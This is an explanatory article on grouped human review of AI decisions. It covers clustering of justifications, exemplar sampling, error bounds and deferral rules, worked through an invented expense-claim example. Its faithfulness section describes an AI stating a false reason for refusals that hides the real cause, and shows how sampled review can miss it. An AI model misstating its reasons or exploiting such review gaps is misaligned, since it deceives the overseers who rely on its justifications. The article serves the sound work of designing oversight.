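# Summarising and grouping AI justifications so that one person can review many similar decisions

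## One reviewer, many similar AI decisions

Grouped review lets one person check a large number of decisions by an AI system. Software groups the decisions by the reasons the AI gave and summarises each group. The person reads the summary and a few of the decisions in full, then gives one verdict for the whole group.

In an invented example, an employer's AI system refuses 10,000 expense claims in a year and writes a reason for each refusal. Each refusal is a *case*, one input on which the system has made one decision, and the reason is its *justification*. At three minutes a case, a reviewer would need 500 hours, or about twelve working weeks, to read everything. If software sorts the refusals into 40 *groups* of 250 with similar justifications, the reviewer can instead read a *group summary* and ten *exemplars*, which are cases read in full, from each group. That makes 440 items, which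 take 22 hours at the same pace.

Reading exemplars takes 20 of the 22 hours, so a reviewer can double the time spent on summaries by adding only two hours. The method saves time because nobody opens 9,600 of the refusals. One *group ruling* covers all 250 cases in a group, so the reviewer has to assume that the 240 unread cases resemble the ten exemplars in whatever matters for the verdict. The reviewer will usually miss a *deviant case*, one that deserves a different verdict from the rest of its group, unless it is an exemplar.

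Some real decisions already come with reasons written case by case. A US creditor who refuses a loan, for example, must send the applicant a notice listing the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that a US bank proposed for choosing those reasons when a machine-learning model made the decision. Software teams already feel pressure on reading time. One of the five practitioners interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) said that checking AI-written code by hand took three to four times as long as generating it, though five interviews are too few to show how common that is.

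Grouped review departs from the usual definition of human oversight. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) describes oversight as a function that takes one input and one machine prediction and returns "accept" or "reject". In grouped review, a single "accept" or "reject" applies to 250 predictions at once.

### The forms a justification can take

| Form | What it consists of | Example for a refused claim |
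|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | A number for each part of the input | Amount +0.6, missing receipt +0.3, staff grade −0.1 |
| Heatmap | Shading over an image | The date on the scanned receipt, shaded red |
| Rule | Conditions that lead to the decision | IF travel AND no receipt THEN refuse |
| Written reason | A sentence or a paragraph | "The hotel bill exceeds the nightly limit." |
| Critique by an AI judge | A second model's comments on the decision | "The refusal overlooks the attached approval." |

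*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the main families of techniques that produce feature weights. The simplest technique deletes or masks one piece of the input and measures how much the output changes. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around a single case. Shapley methods estimate what a feature adds across many combinations of the other features. Written reasons come from a language model, sometimes as step-by-step working before the answer (a chain of thought). Of the forms in the table, only a critique concerns the quality of a decision rather than its cause.

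Some tools mix the forms. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for explaining the verdicts of AI judges that label text as harmful or harmless. A language model proposes reasons for and against each verdict. LIME marks the important words, and the tool keeps only the reasons those words support. In the paper's example, the judge wrongly labels a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. The justification, shortened, is "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads DESPITE culinary context".

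### From 10,000 reasons to 40 verdicts

Justifications for the same fault are rarely worded the same way, so the software first puts them in a common form. In *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025), a tool for finding recurring errors in a language model's answers, an AI judge critiques each answer and a language model reduces each critique to a short, normalised statement. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a system Anthropic uses to study how people use its Claude models, reduces each conversation to a few attributes, such as its topic, before comparing conversations. For images, *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) maps each explanation to parts of the pictured object, so that wings in different photographs can count as the same thing. Details left out of the common form can't affect the grouping. If "hotel £60 over the nightly limit, director's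 approval attached" becomes "hotel over limit", the software groups the claim without taking the approval into account.

The software then needs a number for how alike two justifications are. Feature weights are lists of numbers already. For text the usual instrument is an *embedding*: a model converts a sentence into a long list of numbers, having learned in training to give sentences of similar meaning similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow. The common measure of likeness, cosine similarity, is the cosine of the angle between two arrows **u** and **v**:

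cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Embeddings largely measure whether two texts share a topic, so they can miss a negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested nine embedding models on the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a paraphrase of it and its negation. Eight models placed the headline nearer to the negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two alike. Results were better on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated as near-equivalent, where the paraphrase was nearer about 77% of the time. For pairs rated as only roughly equivalent, the negation was nearer about half the time. A small change inside a long sentence may also have little effect on its embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026)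 gives two near-identical sentences about grant funding whose similarity was 0.96, and 0.98 after one of them was negated.

Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two candidate answers that differed only in the number. The models chose the right answer 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Decisions about expense claims depend on such numbers, yet "over the limit by £4" and "over the limit by £400" could easily be put in the same group.

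One alternative is to compare texts by entailment, meaning whether one statement follows from another. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026), which estimates how certain a language model is of its answers, found that grouping answers by entailment worked better than using embeddings in most configurations. But checking every pair among 10,000 reasons would take about 50 million comparisons, while embedding them needs 10,000 model runs and arithmetic that takes little compute.

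*Clustering* sorts similar items into groups. In the widely used k-means method, the analyst picks the number of groups. The method places that many centre points among the embeddings, assigns every item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The expense claims do not themselves determine that there should be 40 groups. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), which sorted criticisms by human and AI reviewers of papers, chose the number of groups by weighing four statistical indices, and another team might weigh them differently. A good technical score does not guarantee groups that people would recognise. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026), the embedding models that best matched the associations of the people concerned were not the top scorers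 on the Danish part of a standard benchmark.

Unlike 40 equal piles, real groups also vary in size and can overlap. Tamkin and colleagues discard clusters with too few conversations or accounts to protect privacy, but a reviewer of refusals should not discard small groups, because an unusual mistake may well form one. Groups can overlap because CLEAR may link one critique to several issues. In its run on a set of mathematics word problems, 21.6% of answers had at least one issue, and the shares of the nine issues add up to 47.3%, so an answer with any issue belonged to about two groups on average. If a refusal in two groups receives opposite rulings, somebody has to decide which one counts.

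Each group then needs a summary. In Clio, a language model drafts a title and description from a sample of the group, so the text may fit the sample better than the rest. Gajcin and colleagues generate several candidate labels, keep the one that follows from the most members, and merge only the members that support it. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) checks the summary after it is written and flags the group as incoherent if representative members do not support it.

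The choice of examples matters as well as their number. The reviewer is more likely to find mistakes in cases at the edge of a group than in those near its centre, which mostly agree with the summary. But edge cases give a distorted picture of how common mistakes are, so the reviewer needs a random sample to estimate the error rate.

DeepCASE, a tool for sorting network security alerts, lets an analyst label a whole group of alerts after examining a sample. It groups alerts partly by which preceding events a neural network weighted most heavily. According to *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues, 2025), the whole group takes the label of its riskiest member, and later alerts close to the group inherit that label. The tool sends an alert to an analyst individually if the neural network's confidence is too low, if the alert has a type of event absent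 from the training data, or if it is too far from every group. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), DeepCASE cut analysts' workload by more than 90% in its reported evaluation.

Such caution takes more time with expense claims. If the reviewer has to reopen a whole group because one exemplar was wrongly refused, checking the remaining 240 cases takes another 12 hours, more than half the time planned for the entire review.

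### A true summary of a false reason

A justification lacks *faithfulness* if it misstates what produced the decision. A group summary lacks *summary fidelity* if it misrepresents the justifications or decisions it covers. A reviewer cannot detect an unfaithful justification by comparing the summary with the justifications.

Suppose an AI system refuses a £62 taxi claim and gives the reason "receipt illegible", but actually refused it because the journey fell on a Sunday. If the date were changed to Monday and the receipt left alone, the system would approve the claim. The other 249 claims in the group have the same stated reason and the same hidden cause, so "Refused because the receipt is illegible" accurately summarises the stated reasons for all 250. The reviewer opens ten, finds ten faint receipts, and upholds the group. Equally faint receipts from weekday claims that the system paid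 would have exposed the false reason, but the reviewer doesn't see them because the group contains only refusals.

Gajcin and colleagues note that the reasons language models write often sound persuasive but have no causal link to the decision. Sun separates faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people. A reviewer can judge plausibility by reading exemplars, but judging faithfulness requires experiments on the system, such as changing the date on the taxi claim. Shanklin and colleagues prove that even then, established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

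Published scores need careful reading because "fidelity" and "faithfulness" have no settled meanings. Some of the literature that Shanklin and colleagues cite treats the two words as synonyms. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), "faithfulness" can mean that an output fits what the user supplied, or that the stated reasoning matches the model's internal decision process, and researchers often confuse the two. Gajcin and colleagues use "fidelity" for the share of cases in which a condensed set of rules gives the same answer as the AI judge. Their rules scored between 0.57 and 0.98 across two judges and seven datasets. These scores measure summary fidelity against the judge's decisions, so even a perfect score would not show what caused those decisions. For example, if every Sunday claim happened to come with a faint receipt,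 a rule about faint receipts would reproduce all the refusals of Sunday claims, even if the day was the real cause.

### Judging the decisions or learning the policy

The expense reviewer has to say whether refusals were right, but much of the research on condensing explanations aims instead to convey how a system behaves in general. Researchers call an explanation of one prediction *local* and an explanation of many predictions, or of the whole model, *global* (*Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, 2020). *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how selecting or clustering local explanations can yield global ones, but warns that a global explanation may give an inaccurate reason for a single case. For example, "The system refuses hotel bills over £180" can be a fair account of the policy but the wrong reason for a particular refusal. Applying a local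 explanation to other cases can also mislead. According to *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), a rule that explains one case may also fit others but predict their outcomes wrongly.

Gajcin et al. gave 18 colleagues one of two kinds of condensed rules and asked them to predict whether the AI judge would call each of ten prompts harmful. The group with the new rules was right 60% of the time and the comparison group 58%, which was not a significant difference. This is discouraging for learning a policy from a summary, but it is little evidence of whether people can catch errors. A reviewer could predict every refusal of a hotel bill over £180 and still not notice that one of the bills should have been allowed because a director had approved it.

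The user study of CLEAR is no better as a test. Twelve AI practitioners and researchers explored the tool and, in a questionnaire, rated it 4.25 out of 5 for saving time and 3.83 for trustworthiness, but the study did not count the errors they missed. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies a more suitable standard, whether people decide better with the explanation than without it. In one of the two experiments it reanalysed, on spotting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions, but each explanation covered a single text rather than a group.

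## How review time trades against missed errors

The reviewer of the 10,000 refusals would like to spend few hours and leave few wrong refusals standing. The hours, or review burden, are easy to add up in advance:

burden = G × (s + m × t) + I × t

G is the number of groups, s the time to read one group summary, m the number of exemplars per group and t the time to read one case. I is the number of cases that fit no group, which the reviewer must review individually. The original plan of 40 groups with ten exemplars each takes 40 × (3 + 30) = 1,320 minutes, the same 22 hours as before. Two hundred refusals that fit no group would add another ten hours.

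The harm is a sum over the deviant cases:

expected harm = Σ (chance of missing the case × cost of missing it)

Wrongly refusing to pay for a £900 flight hurts an employee more than wrongly refusing a £4 bus fare. Before a review starts, the team knows every quantity in the first formula but almost nothing in the second, because the review is meant to find the number of deviant cases. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 refusals (2%) are wrong, five in each group of 250.

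### The chance of missing every wrong refusal

Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. A reviewer can draw ten cases from a group of 250 in C(250, 10) ways. The draws that contain no wrong refusal take all ten cases from the 245 sound ones, and there are C(245, 10) of those. In a random sample every draw is equally likely, so for a group of n cases with d deviant ones, the chance that m exemplars miss all of them is

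C(n − d, m) / C(n, m)

In this example, a reviewer who reads ten exemplars from a group containing five wrong refusals has about a 0.81 chance of seeing only sound ones and upholding the whole group. Reading fifty exemplars lowers that chance to 0.32, and lowering it to 0.05 takes 112. Over 40 groups, reading 112 each means 4,480 cases and 224 hours of reading, compared with 20 hours in the original plan.

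Even this is too optimistic, because the reviewer must also decide what to do after finding a wrong refusal. The reviewer can correct that case and uphold the rest, but this catches only the wrong refusals that are exemplars. With ten exemplars, each wrong refusal has a 96% chance of being missed. The reviewer can instead reopen the group and read every case, which misses the wrong refusals only if none of the five was in the sample. A third option, DeepCASE's rule of labelling a group by its riskiest case, takes no extra reading but may result in paying many claims that should have been refused. The table gives the expected results, with two hours of summary reading included in every plan except the last.

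| Exemplars per group | On finding a wrong refusal | Where the 200 wrong refusals are | Hours | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Correct that case only | Five in every group | 22 | 192 |
| 112 | Correct that case only | Five in every group | 226 | 110 |
| 10 | Reopen the group | Five in every group | 111 | 163 |
| 112 | Reopen the group | Five in every group | 488 | 10 |
| 10 | Reopen the group | Fifty in each of four groups | 65 | 21 |
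| All 250 | Correct that case | Anywhere | 500 | 0 |

With 112 exemplars and reopening, the reviewer finds 95% of the wrong refusals but saves only 12 of the 500 hours. Reading the larger samples takes nearly half the time, and almost every group then fails, so the reviewer has to read it to the end.

The fifth plan does far better with the same ten exemplars because the wrong refusals are grouped together. If 50 of the 250 cases in a group are wrong, ten random exemplars miss them all only about one time in ten. Grouped review therefore works best when the mistakes are concentrated in a few groups. There is some reason to hope for this. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI errors are correlated across cases in a way that one person's slips are not. But mistakes with a shared cause end up in one group only if that cause shows in the justifications.

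Sampling would be pointless if the reviewer already knew each group's error rate. Reading one case takes time t and prevents an average harm of p × c, where p is the group's error rate and c is the harm from one missed error. Every case in the group is worth reading if p × c exceeds t, and none is if it falls short. If a case takes three minutes to read and a wrong refusal is valued at an hour of somebody's time, the break-even error rate is 3/60, or 5%. A group with 2% wrong is then not worth opening, while a group with 20% wrong is worth reading in full, and a sample helps the reviewer tell them apart. In the table, where the mistakes are spread evenly, ten exemplars with reopening take 111 hours of work and leave 163 hours of harm, a total of 274 hours, compared with 200 for no review. Where the mistakes are bunched, the total is 86 hours.

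The answer depends heavily on how many hours a missed error is counted as. If a wrong refusal counts as ten hours, the break-even rate drops to 0.5%, and reading all 10,000 cases becomes the sensible choice. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how one AI reviewer makes a similar choice when checking financial figures in AI-written drafts. In the prompt, a look-up counted as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours, which made checking every line worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. When told the true error rate, the AI reviewer almost always checked either nothing or everything, and it switched near the break-even point. Human reviewers may well behave differently.

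### What a clean sample proves

A reviewer who has read ten sound refusals has to infer what error rates are plausible for the whole group. If a share p of a large group is wrong, ten random cases will all be sound with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.26. So at 95% confidence, ten sound refusals rule out only error rates above roughly 26%. In a group of exactly 250, as many as 63 wrong refusals remain possible at that confidence level.

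All 40 samples together make 400 cases, and 400 clean cases bring the limit down to about 0.75%, or 75 wrong refusals among the 10,000. (A handy approximation for large samples is three divided by the number of clean cases.)

These limits hold under conditions that a real review can easily break:

- Chance alone picks the exemplars.
- The reviewer fixes the sample size beforehand and does not stop early or carry on according to what turns up.
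- The set of cases stays fixed. Refusals that join the group next month, perhaps from an updated AI system, are outside the claim.
- The reviewer recognises every wrong refusal on reading it.

The last condition is doubtful, because people are worse at spotting errors when errors are rare. If the reviewer recognises only 70% of the wrong refusals among the exemplars, the chance of missing all five wrong refusals in a group rises from 0.81 to 0.87. Ten cases that look correct to the reviewer would then be consistent with an error rate as high as 37%.

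The pooled limit of 0.75% applies to the average across all groups, so a single group can have a much higher error rate. Suppose 39 groups have no errors and the fortieth contains 50 wrong refusals. The overall error rate is 0.5%, which is within the limit, but a fifth of the decisions in the fortieth group are wrong, and there is a 10% chance that none of its ten exemplars is one of them. If the reviewer wants limits that hold for all 40 groups at once with 95% confidence, the simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% risk by 40, which raises the limit for each group from 26% to about 49%.

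Factories face the same problem when they test a few parts from a delivery to decide whether to accept it. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* traces one family of plans to Dodge and Romig, who worked at the Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1920s and early 1930s. Some of their plans limit the faults in each delivery, which takes larger samples than limiting only the average over many deliveries, as their other plans do.

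If inspectors check every part in any delivery that fails its sample and replace the faulty ones, the average share of faulty parts passed on has a ceiling, however bad the incoming parts are. A low fault rate leaves few faults to pass on, and at a high rate most deliveries fail and are fully inspected. For groups of 250 refusals, each reopened if any of its ten exemplars is wrong, the chapter's formula gives a ceiling of about 3.4%, reached when about 9% of refusals are wrong. At that rate the reviewer would reopen about 25 of the 40 groups and work about 317 hours. The ceiling assumes random samples and a reviewer who catches every mistake in the samples and reopened groups. Because it is an average, a particular group with 20% of its refusals wrong can still pass.

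A sampling plan needs a much larger sample when it has to separate similar error rates. One plan in the chapter is designed to accept a delivery of 500 parts about 95% of the time if 5% are faulty, but only about 20% of the time if 15% are faulty. It requires checking 51 parts. If the higher fault rate is 8% instead of 15%, the sample grows to 226 parts, nearly half the delivery.

Sampling in two stages recovers some of that. For deliveries of 1,000, the chapter compares a single sample of 134 with a first sample of 88, followed by another 88 only if the first contains two or three faults. The two plans give the buyer almost the same protection, but the two-stage plan needs fewer tests on average at every fault rate. Two-stage sampling would suit grouped review well because a reviewer can open ten more refusals immediately, whereas a laboratory may have to wait days for each round of results.

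### Choosing the exemplars

All these calculations assume that the exemplars are chosen at random. Typical cases, from the centre of a group, quickly show whether the summary describes most of the group, but neither they nor cases from the edge can be used to estimate the error rate.

A reviewer can mix the methods by keeping separate counts. With seven random exemplars and three from the edge, only the seven support a statistical claim. If all seven are clean, the error rate could still be as high as 35%, compared with 26% for ten clean random exemplars. The wider range is worth accepting if edge cases really do hold more of the mistakes.

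Reading the cases with the highest stakes removes the terms in the harm formula where an error would do the most harm. It also limits how much money can be wrongly refused. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) considers an auditor who wants to know what fraction of a company's recorded money is misstated. An auditor who must be completely certain should work down from the largest transaction and stop when the unread ones make up less than the tolerated fraction of the total. Similarly, if the unread refusals add up to 5% of the money claimed, wrong refusals among them can't exceed 5% of it. This doesn't limit how many employees are wrongly refused, and small claims may matter a good deal to the people who made them.

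An auditor who accepts a small risk of being wrong, say 1%, can stop much sooner by sampling at random with unequal chances. Shekhar and colleagues draw large transactions more often, then weight each finding to correct for the unequal chances. They can also use predictions from an AI system to draw suspicious items more often. Good predictions make the estimate precise quickly, and the method adjusts to disregard useless ones. The confidence interval is valid however good the predictions are and whenever the auditor decides to stop, so the sample size need not be fixed beforehand. The auditor can make a statistical claim because each item's chance of selection is known.

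Reviewing only flagged cases does not show how many errors are in the rest, so the review also needs a random sample of those. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives the example of an invented conference at which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of the 200. From these figures alone, the nominations could contain between 13% and 100% of the acceptable papers. Measuring the overlap between the reviewers' nominations narrows the range to between 13% and 44%, provided the reviewers tend to agree. Only a random audit of the unnominated papers can establish how many acceptable ones the reviewers missed. Estimating the rate of missed papers to within five percentage points would use 192 of the 200 extra expert reviews available to the conference.

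### More and smaller groups

Dividing the refusals into 100 groups of 100 raises the review time from 22 hours to 55, if the reviewer still reads a summary and ten exemplars for each group. Whether this catches more mistakes depends on how the refusals are grouped. If the 200 wrong refusals remain evenly spread, each group has two, and the probability that the ten exemplars include neither is 0.81, the same as before. If the reviewer also reopens every group in which an exemplar was wrong, the review takes 141 hours instead of 111 and misses 162 wrong refusals instead of 163.

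A single group might hold 250 hotel bills over the limit, 50 of which had a director's approval and should be paid. Splitting off those 50 adds one more summary and ten more exemplars, or 33 minutes of reading. Both new groups are uniform, so one exemplar from each is enough to decide all its cases. At the extreme, putting each of the 10,000 cases in its own group would prevent any mixing, but reading a summary and an exemplar for each would take 1,000 hours, twice as long as reading the cases without grouping.

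Grouping can also make an estimate of the overall error rate more precise. *Stratified sampling* divides the population into groups (strata), samples each one, and combines the results. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) explains that sampling every group removes the variation between groups, leaving only the variation within them. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) grouped images by how well a model was likely to perform on them. Their accuracy estimates were consistently more precise than those from simple random sampling, with efficiency gains of up to tenfold.

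A team that groups refusals by justification should expect a smaller gain, because when errors are rare there is little variation between groups to remove. Even if all 200 wrong refusals were in four of the 40 groups, taking ten cases from each group would reduce the variance of the estimate by only 18% compared with drawing 400 cases from the whole pile.

The bigger gain comes from reading more cases in groups where outcomes vary more. The ideal rule, Neyman allocation, samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. Here it would put all 400 exemplars into the four mixed groups and cut the variance by more than 90%. But this requires knowing which four groups are mixed, and a reviewer who knew that would have little need for the sample. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also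 objects that estimating how much each group varies would itself take many human verdicts. It instead uses the model's scores to choose informative cases inside each group and then corrects for the uneven selection.

An AI system's scores can also mislead when they are used to set how many cases a person reviews from each group. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) divided a fixed number of human labels among groups according to how uncertain each group looked from its automatic scores. This lowered the estimate's error for 13 of 19 systems, but the change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. For one system, the top group's scores were so close to certainty that the rule cut the group's share from 25 labels to five, although people had labelled only 77% of that group positive. A reviewer who reads the fewest cases where the AI is most confident runs the same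 risk.

### Losses over layers of summary

Large reviews often stack summaries. For example, software might shorten each written reason to a standard phrase, condense each group's phrases into a summary, and then condense 40 group summaries into a page for a manager. If each layer keeps 95% of the details that matter for a verdict, and the losses are independent, the manager's page keeps about 86% of them (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). For the page to keep 95%, each layer would have to keep 98.3%.

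Treating each layer's losses as independent is a convenient assumption. If every layer tends to drop the same kind of detail, the total retained could stay near 95%. If each drops a different 5% of the original, the total falls to 85%. Overlapping losses preserve more detail overall but may be worse for the people concerned, because one kind of claim then loses its decisive detail every time.

### When to call in a human

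The individual cases in the burden formula are those the AI system hands over to a person, and a large literature on *learning to defer* studies how to choose them. When all mistakes are equally serious, the best rule, according to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), is to hand over a case when the person is more likely to be right than the system's top answer. A person can do better than even an ideal model by knowing something that isn't in the file, for instance that the director approved the hotel by telephone.

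Review also takes up people's time. Let c be the burden of one review as a fraction of the harm from a wrong acceptance. If reviewers are never wrong, the system should act alone when its confidence is at least 1 − c. Three minutes of reading against an hour of harm puts the threshold at 0.95, which is the 5% break-even rate again. When many cases have similar scores, a small change in those scores can greatly change how many cases need review. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes a model answering mathematics problems with c set at 0.10, and so a threshold of 0.90. A recalibration moved the model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero. In practice, c also varies. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models reviewers with limited capacity, for whom the burden of one more case depends on the current workload.

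Both rules rely on confidence scores that mean what they appear to mean. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, prove a result that doesn't. In their basic method, a person checks every decision whose confidence is below a moving threshold, plus a random fraction γ of the rest. An error found below the threshold nudges the threshold down a little. An error found by a spot check pushes it up sharply, because if γ is 5%, each error found that way stands for about 20. The target α is the share of the AI's errors allowed to escape unchecked, and η sets how far the threshold moves each time. If Err is the expected number of escaped errors divided by the expected number of all errors, then

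|Err − α| ≤ (1/η + 1/γ) / expected number of errors

The theorem makes no assumptions about the data or the quality of the scores, but it does assume that the reviewer is always right. Random checking alone would have to cover 90% of decisions to let through only 10% of the errors, so useful scores can save a lot of work.

For the expense claims, however, the guarantee is weak. With γ and η both at 0.05 and 200 wrong refusals, the right-hand side is 40/200, or 0.2, so a target of 10% guarantees only that at most 30% escape. Gibbs and colleagues also give a version for decisions checked in batches, which multiplies the 1/γ term by the size of the largest batch. With batches of 250, the bound is about 25, which guarantees nothing because a share can't exceed 1.

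They offer another version for rare errors, which limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions. With the same settings and a target of 0.5%, it guarantees that unchecked errors make up at most 0.9% of the 10,000 decisions, so up to 90 of the 200 errors could still escape. In their two tests on screening unsafe AI responses, 30% and 21% of the items counted as errors, far more than the 2% assumed here. The escape rate stayed close to the target in the first test, and two of their three methods slightly exceeded it in the second.

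A person can also judge only part of a case. Tan and colleagues ask which parts are worth a human opinion when an AI system has already assessed them all. For a linear model, their rule favours parts where the human judgment matters to the outcome and is hard to predict from the AI's assessment. They tested it on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using human judgments that a language model had extracted from existing reviews. With human judgments on three of ten aspects, the best rule predicted reviewers' average scores about as well as with all ten.

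Tan and colleagues do not claim a saving in hours, because a reviewer must read most of a paper to judge even one aspect. The rule also never selected ethics, which fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed. Tan and colleagues recommend that people judge aspects like ethics whatever the rule selects, and that reviewers examine a random share of cases in full.

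## Grouping cases by numerical explanations

When justifications are numbers, software can compare them without first rewriting them in a common form. Two early methods used such comparisons to help people judge a model from a small part of its behaviour. DeepCASE, the tool for sorting security alerts, goes further by applying one analyst's verdict to thousands of cases.

### Picking cases that cover the important features

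SP-LIME comes from the inventors of LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, assumed that a person will read only a fixed number of explanations and asked which ones to show. Their method runs LIME on every case and puts the results in a table with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's weight in case i, ignoring its sign. A feature's importance is the square root of its column total:

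Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

A set of chosen cases *covers* a feature if the feature has some weight in at least one of them, and the set's coverage is the total importance of the features it covers. Finding the set with the highest coverage is impractical when there are many cases, so SP-LIME repeatedly adds the case that raises coverage most. This achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible coverage.

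Suppose that LIME gives these weights for four refused expense claims:

| Claim | Amount | Missing receipt | Weekend | Staff grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Importance | 1.05 | 1.18 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Claims 1 and 2 each have a coverage of 2.23, so SP-LIME starts with one of them, say claim 1. Claim 2 would then add nothing, claim 3 would add 0.45 and claim 4 would add 0.63. A reviewer with time for two claims reads claims 1 and 4.

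SP-LIME is a sensible way to learn which features the system uses, but it is poor at finding deviant cases. If claim 2 is the one with a director's approval attached, SP-LIME shows it last. An unusual combination of common features adds no coverage either, and features that affect few cases have low importance, so SP-LIME tends to show the causes of a rare mistake late. It also doesn't specify which unread cases each chosen case represents, so the reviewer has no group to rule on.

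Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the cases SP-LIME chose helped people pick the better of two models that sorted texts into Christianity and atheism. One model, trained on newsgroup posts, relied on accidental clues such as header words. It scored 94.0% on other posts from the same collection but only 57.3% on web pages. The other, trained on cleaned posts, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Crowd workers read explanations for six documents and said which model would do better in the real world. When the six were picked at random, 75% of workers chose correctly, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), and SP-LIME's selection raised that share considerably.

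In a second experiment, workers read ten posts with explanations and marked words the worse model should ignore. Three rounds, averaging 3.6 minutes each, produced a model that did much better on the web pages. Posts chosen by SP-LIME led to bigger gains than random ones. Workers were not asked to find the individual posts that the model had misclassified.

SP-LIME reduces the number of explanations a person has to read, but it still has to compute one for every case before it can select which to show. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that an explanation took under three seconds for a model made of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for an image-recognition network. At those speeds, explaining 10,000 decisions would take about eight hours with the first model and 69 days with the second, though computers have become faster since 2016.

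### Clustering heatmaps

Unlike SP-LIME, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) does sort cases into groups. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, mainly applied it to image classifiers, using heatmaps as the justifications. To make a heatmap, they start with the model's output score and pass it backwards through the network. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

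Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rᵢ is the relevance of neuron i and zᵢⱼ is its contribution to neuron j. The relevance of all the pixels adds up to the output score. SpRAy then works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the images of horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small, uniform size.
3. Measure how similar the heatmaps are and treat the similarities as links in a network. Spectral clustering looks for sets of heatmaps with strong links inside the set and weak links to the rest.
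4. Decide how many groups there are from the eigenvalues, a list of numbers calculated from the network. If the network fell into four unconnected pieces, the first four eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would not. Real groups overlap, so the analyst looks for a large jump between neighbouring values.

An optional last step plots the heatmaps in two dimensions. According to *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends SpRAy to larger datasets, Lapuschkin and colleagues identified the groups manually. The extension also produces a plot for people to inspect, so human judgment still helps decide what counts as a group.

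In an analysis of an older type of classifier trained on a standard set of 9,963 photographs, SpRAy found four groups among the horse pictures. In one group the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings. In the other two it relied on a source tag, a line of copyright text that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. The tag accounted for two groups because SpRAy separated upright pictures from wide ones, so a reviewer would have had to rule on the same fault twice.

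Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the cause by editing pictures. The classifier no longer recognised a horse when they removed the tag, and it labelled a sports car as a horse when they added the tag. They had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so this case showed only that SpRAy could find a known fault. SpRAy also revealed a new one, in a neural network that recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make pictures square. Nobody had spotted this when inspecting heatmaps by hand for all 20 types of object.

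The older classifier's accuracy scores gave little sign that it relied on the source tag. Its average precision on horses was 80.5%, compared with 81.6% for a neural network that relied on the animal. A reviewer asked to judge only whether each decision was right would have upheld both source-tag groups, because the pictures did show horses. Grouping by justification exposed a bad reason behind correct decisions. It could help the expense reviewer in the same way, but only if the reviewer is allowed to reject a reason while upholding the refusals.

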